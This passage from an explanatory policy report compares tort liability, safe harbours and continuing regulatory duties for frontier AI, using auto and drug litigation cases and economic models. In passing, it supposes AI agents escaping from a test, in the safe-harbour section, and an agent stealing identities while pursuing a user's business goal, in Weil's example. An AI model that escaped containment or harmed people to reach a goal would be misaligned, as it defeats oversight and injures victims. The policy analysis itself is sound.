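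The lawsuit came too late for most of those people, and it did not uncover all the evidence. GM failed to produce the form on which DeGiorgio had approved the change, and Congress later obtained it from the company that made the switch. Only settlements above $5 million needed approval from GM's general counsel, its top lawyer, so the company could settle a series of death claims without the matter reaching that office. Emails from another lawsuit showed that GM ordered half a million replacement switches nearly two months before it told the government of the defect, according to Michigan Public's *New revelation in General Motors ignition switch recall* (2014).

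Reynolds (2017), in *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process*, studied how lawsuits contribute to car recalls. According to a summary in *Litigation's Safety Role* (2019), a fact sheet from the Center for Justice & Democracy, which campaigns for the right to sue, recalls that followed lawsuits were on average four times as large as other recalls, and the vast majority involved more dangerous defects. Lawyers have good reason to choose large, dangerous defects, so the comparison cannot show how many of these recalls would have happened anyway. Individual cases are better evidence that lawsuits contribute to recalls, because in some of them lawyers uncovered defects that neither the makers nor the regulator had fully understood.

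Kesselheim and Avorn examined eight drugs and concluded that litigation or government investigations had played an important role in each case. New York's attorney general found that GlaxoSmithKline had not published trial data showing a higher risk of suicide among adolescents taking the antidepressant Paxil. The company released the data after the state sued. But Kesselheim and Avorn chose drugs that had already led to legal action, so their cases cannot show how often lawsuits reveal risks that regulators miss. They were also writing before Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in 2007. Lawsuits can also spread false alarms. The maker of Bendectin, a nausea medicine that is probably safe, withdrew it after plaintiffs relied on flawed science to claim that it caused birth defects.

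Jacob and Shapira (2022), in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, argue that negligence cases reveal more than strict liability cases do, because to prove negligence a claimant has to find out what the company knew, what it could have done and how it compares with its competitors. In one of their examples, a farmer's lawsuit against the chemical company DuPont uncovered internal documents about C8, a toxic chemical that the company had released for decades without telling the public or regulators. The documents eventually led the US Environmental Protection Agency to regulate C8. Jacob and Shapira also point out that doctors' organisations in several countries lobbied for strict liability in the 1990s. In their view, doctors were more afraid of harm to their reputations than of having to pay compensation, which insurance usually covered.

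Ramakrishnan accepts that this argument has force but doubts that claimants would stop investigating if proof became easier, because evidence of serious wrongdoing still increases what they can win. Many of the early chatbot lawsuits allege that OpenAI cut its safety testing short to release a model sooner.

### When each effect is stronger

A lawsuit can expose what a company already knows, but usually only after someone has been hurt and has worked out whom to sue. GM, Bayer and DuPont all had incriminating documents in their files. Fear of liability does harm earlier, when it discourages a company from running a test or writing up a worrying result, and a lawsuit can't recover the results of a test that nobody ran.

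When a harm is common, outsiders can make up for some of the missing tests by studying the injuries, as researchers did with Vioxx. Before a rare, severe failure, there may be no injuries to study, and the best evidence of the danger may be a test that only the developer can run. For such failures, the fact that liability discourages testing is likely to matter more than what claimants' lawyers uncover.

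Lawsuits over smaller harms may reveal how a developer tests its models, which also matters for larger dangers. They reveal less if the parties keep the evidence secret. In 2005 Eli Lilly agreed to pay $690 million to settle more than 8,000 lawsuits over its antipsychotic drug Zyprexa. The agreement required documents from the lawsuits, including data on how often patients suffered side effects, to stay confidential.

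The law can change the balance between these effects. The table shows the developer's expected costs under different rules, using the earlier example of the hidden flaw.

| Rule | Does not investigate | Investigates | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | $1.75 million | $2.2 million | Does not investigate |
| Claimants cannot use the investigators' report | $1.75 million | $1.55 million | Investigates and repairs any flaw |
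| The law requires an investigation, and a developer that skips it is certain to lose in court | $2.5 million | $2.2 million | Investigates and repairs any flaw |
| A developer that failed to investigate pays 50 per cent more in damages | $2.63 million | $2.2 million | Investigates and repairs any flaw |
| Investigating gives complete protection from lawsuits | $1.75 million | $1 million | Investigates but does not repair |
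| Federal law blocks all claims | $0 | $1 million | Does not investigate |

### Reports as evidence and safe harbours

Complying with a continuing duty can lead to lawsuits. Morgan Lewis' *Automotive Manufacturers* (2025) reports that claimants increasingly use recalls as the starting point for class actions, alleging that the maker knew of the defect before selling the car or that the recall repair was inadequate. Companies may also worry that anything they tell a regulator will end up in court. Alston & Bird (2015) describes a ruling that GM did not give up legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers confidential, when it provided information to NHTSA. The law firm warns that if other courts decide differently, companies might speak less freely to NHTSA or stop using lawyers to investigate defects.

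US law already protects some safety work. Claimants in federal court cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence. They also cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in a lawsuit for damages, though they can use facts its investigators collected. Under a 2005 law, hospitals can send confidential reports of errors to patient-safety organisations, and patients can still obtain their ordinary medical records.

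A safe harbour for AI incidents could follow the same pattern. If a developer gave a regulator a candid analysis of why its agents escaped from a test, claimants could not use that analysis but could still demand the agents' logs. This would remove much of the penalty for investigating. Protecting the logs as well would make it much harder for victims to prove their claims and for outsiders to learn what the developer had left out of its analysis.

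Lawmakers could also excuse a developer from punitive damages if it reported a danger promptly and tried to fix it. Victims would still receive compensation, and the developer would have less to fear from knowing about the danger. Excusing the developer from all damages would go too far, because a developer that did not have to pay for harm would take less care to prevent it, as in the self-reporting model.

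### Breaking the rules and following them

When courts treat a broken safety rule as evidence of negligence, liability helps enforce continuing duties. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider this especially valuable where regulators struggle to detect violations. A developer might ignore California's maximum penalty of $1 million but still worry that the same violation could make it lose a $500 million lawsuit. If the law requires the developer to look for dangers, the risk of losing such a lawsuit gives it a stronger reason to do so.

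However, claimants normally still have to show that obeying the rule would have prevented the harm. If a developer failed to report a near miss, for example, claimants might have to show what the regulator would have done with the report. California's duty to follow a published safety framework also gives developers a reason to promise less if they expect courts to treat every broken promise as evidence of negligence.

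Compliance usually counts as evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't guarantee that a company will win. Some US lawmakers have tried to give compliance more weight. The House of Representatives passed legislation in 2004 and 2005 that would have barred punitive damages over drugs that met FDA standards, unless the maker had obtained approval by fraud, but the Senate did not approve it.

Developers might accept audits, disclosure and strict safety standards in return for liability protection, because they would then know what they will owe. Without that protection, a developer could pay to meet every regulatory requirement and still lose in court because a jury wanted more. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) supports the related approach of easing rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer. Liability protection could also attract developers to a voluntary scheme that a legislature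 was unwilling to make compulsory.

Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that developers would then have less reason to do more than the standard required, and that safety practices could stop improving while still at an early stage. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025), by staff of the Institute for Law & AI, calls such protection "a risky bet" while the size of the risks is uncertain and nobody has identified robust safeguards. The institute's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) adds that insurance probably won't work without liability. An insurer that never has to pay a claim has no reason to inspect the developer.

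This caution is justified for rare severe failures. In the table, a developer with complete protection investigates because the law rewards it, but then saves $2 million by not fixing the flaw. Lawmakers could require it to fix what it finds, but a regulator would have to judge whether the fix was good enough. Protection is safer where regulators already know which precautions work. Where they don't, it would be better to limit punitive damages and leave ordinary compensation in place.

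### When federal law blocks state claims

Most US injury claims rest on state law, which Congress can override. In January 2006 the FDA declared that its decisions should override almost all state action on drug safety, including lawsuits. That May, a federal court cited this position when it dismissed a claim that Paxil's maker had failed to warn about suicidal thoughts, as Kesselheim and Avorn describe.

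The Supreme Court rejected the FDA's position in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), ruling six to three that the agency's approval of a drug's label did not block a patient's claim that the warning was inadequate. The patient, Diana Levine, had lost part of an arm after the anti-nausea drug Phenergan entered an artery during an injection. The majority reasoned that the maker could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. It also reasoned that lawsuits uncover unknown hazards and encourage companies to disclose risks promptly.

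A year earlier, in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court had blocked many claims over medical devices that passed the FDA's most demanding review. Congress had expressly overridden state device requirements that differed from federal ones, but had not done so for prescription drugs.

A future federal AI law could take either approach. If it did not mention lawsuits, a developer free to add safeguards at any time would look more like the drug maker in *Wyeth*. If Congress blocked claims before a regulator could enforce effective duties, a developer would have little legal reason to look for rare dangers. Claimants would also lose the power to demand the developer's documents.

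### Extra damages for failing to look

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could discourage developers from remaining ignorant of harms by increasing their liability. A developer that lost a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or did not hire competent independent investigators. It could also pay extra damages if it caused a catastrophe after failing to use a precaution that a comparable developer already used. Its senior managers and directors could be personally liable if it caused a catastrophe without having hired independent investigators.

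In the example, raising damages by more than about 26 per cent would make the developer investigate. But this works only for harm the developer can afford to pay for. For larger disasters, personal liability could still influence its managers, unless the company or an insurer agreed to pay on their behalf, or the managers thought a disaster too unlikely to worry about. Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes can fully overcome the incentive to avoid knowledge.

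Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could require developers to investigate and document risks, or specify that doing so counts as evidence of reasonable care. With both rules in place, developers would have more to lose by not investigating, and finding a risk would expose them to less liability.

### Models of using both

In Shavell's 1984 version of the model described earlier, a regulator should set a lower standard when liability also applies than when it doesn't.

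Suppose the two companies that could cause $50 million and $150 million of harm can both pay in full, but victims have only an 80 per cent chance of suing successfully. Under strict liability alone, the companies take the care appropriate to harms of $40 million and $120 million. Under regulation alone, both must take the care appropriate to $100 million. With both tools, the regulator can lower its standard to the care appropriate to $50 million. The safer company then takes the right amount of care, while liability still leads the more dangerous one to take the care appropriate to $120 million. This works better than either tool alone, provided that meeting the standard does not protect a company from lawsuits.

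In 1990, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson examined negligence when companies are unsure what a court will accept as reasonable care. The uncertainty can lead to too little care or too much. In the earlier example of a $2 million precaution against a $500 million harm, a developer will skip the precaution if it believes its chance of losing in court is 30 per cent whether or not it takes it.

Another developer might spend $3 million to cut the risk of the same harm from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, although this reduces expected harm by only $1 million. If the spending also cut its chance of losing in court from 80 per cent to zero, the developer would save $4 million in expected damages. A minimum standard can correct too little care, but it can't prevent this kind of overspending. Kolstad and colleagues found that a regulator correcting for too little care should set its standard below the level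 that is best for society, because negligence liability also encourages companies to take care.

Schmitz showed in 2000 that using both liability and regulation can be best when companies differ in wealth. Suppose one developer has $5 billion in assets and another has $40 billion. Both choose from the safety regimes in the earlier table, and the regulator can enforce only the advanced regime. Under strict liability alone, the poorer developer chooses the basic regime and the richer one chooses the comprehensive regime. Under regulation alone, both adopt the advanced regime. Under both, the poorer developer adopts the advanced regime and the richer one adopts the comprehensive regime.

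In these models, the tools complement each other when each corrects a weakness in the other, and become substitutes when one already works well. If every developer could pay damages in full and victims always won their cases, strict liability would make a safety standard unnecessary. If a regulator knew the best precautions for every developer and could enforce them, liability would add legal costs without improving care, though victims would still need compensation.

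All three models assume that companies already know how care affects the risk, so they leave out the possibility that a company avoids learning about a danger because it fears a lawsuit. They also leave out what regulators learn from lawsuits. A duty to investigate could make liability and continuing duties work better together than the models predict, while broad secrecy or complete protection from lawsuits could make them work worse.

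### Which should come first

Weil would govern AI mainly through liability. Developers know more than governments about how to manage the risks, and Weil argues that liability uses private expertise whereas detailed rules displace it. SB 358, a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design, takes this approach. For example, a user might ask an AI agent to start a profitable business, and the agent might steal people's identities. The developer would be liable if a person would have been liable for the same conduct and neither the user nor any company that modified the model had intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. Weil would combine liability with other rules. A federal law could, for instance, also require insurance, safety testing and disclosure.

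Schwarcz and Wolff would begin with reporting and transparency. They point out that for many years companies did not have to report most cyberattacks and often kept them secret, partly for fear of lawsuits. Insurers and governments therefore had little evidence about which safeguards worked. Congress passed a broader reporting law in 2022, but Schwarcz and Wolff think it could have done so twenty years earlier. They argue that governments should not repeat that delay with AI by expecting insurers to collect the information.

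Ramakrishnan's view of liability has changed. In May 2024, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung wrote that if they had to choose, regulation was probably better than liability for governing frontier AI. That September, Ramakrishnan argued in *The Wall Street Journal* for building on tort law, which covers most injury claims, because detailed regulation might be premature while AI safety was poorly understood and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026, Ramakrishnan thought that these capabilities were emerging while AI safety was still poorly understood, and that liability alone was inadequate and in some respects harmful.

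Ramakrishnan argues that liability alone is not enough, partly because of its effect on investigation and disclosure, and partly because a developer facing ruinous claims may take even greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan still wants negligence law to apply, but alongside independent bodies with legal powers to check that developers investigate and reduce their risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that, under liability alone, the developers most eager to release models may be those that most underestimate the danger, which is a further reason for common safety requirements.

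The disagreement between Weil and Ramakrishnan depends partly on whether the threat of damages makes developers look for dangers or avoid finding them. GM and Bayer both faced liability, yet neither dealt properly with early warnings. But both also had to report to regulators, and lawsuits brought out much of what this reporting had not revealed.

Weil objects to regulation mainly because officials would have to agree on how large the risks are and choose the right precautions. This objection is much weaker against a duty to investigate and disclose, because officials can require developers to look for dangers before anyone agrees on how serious they are.
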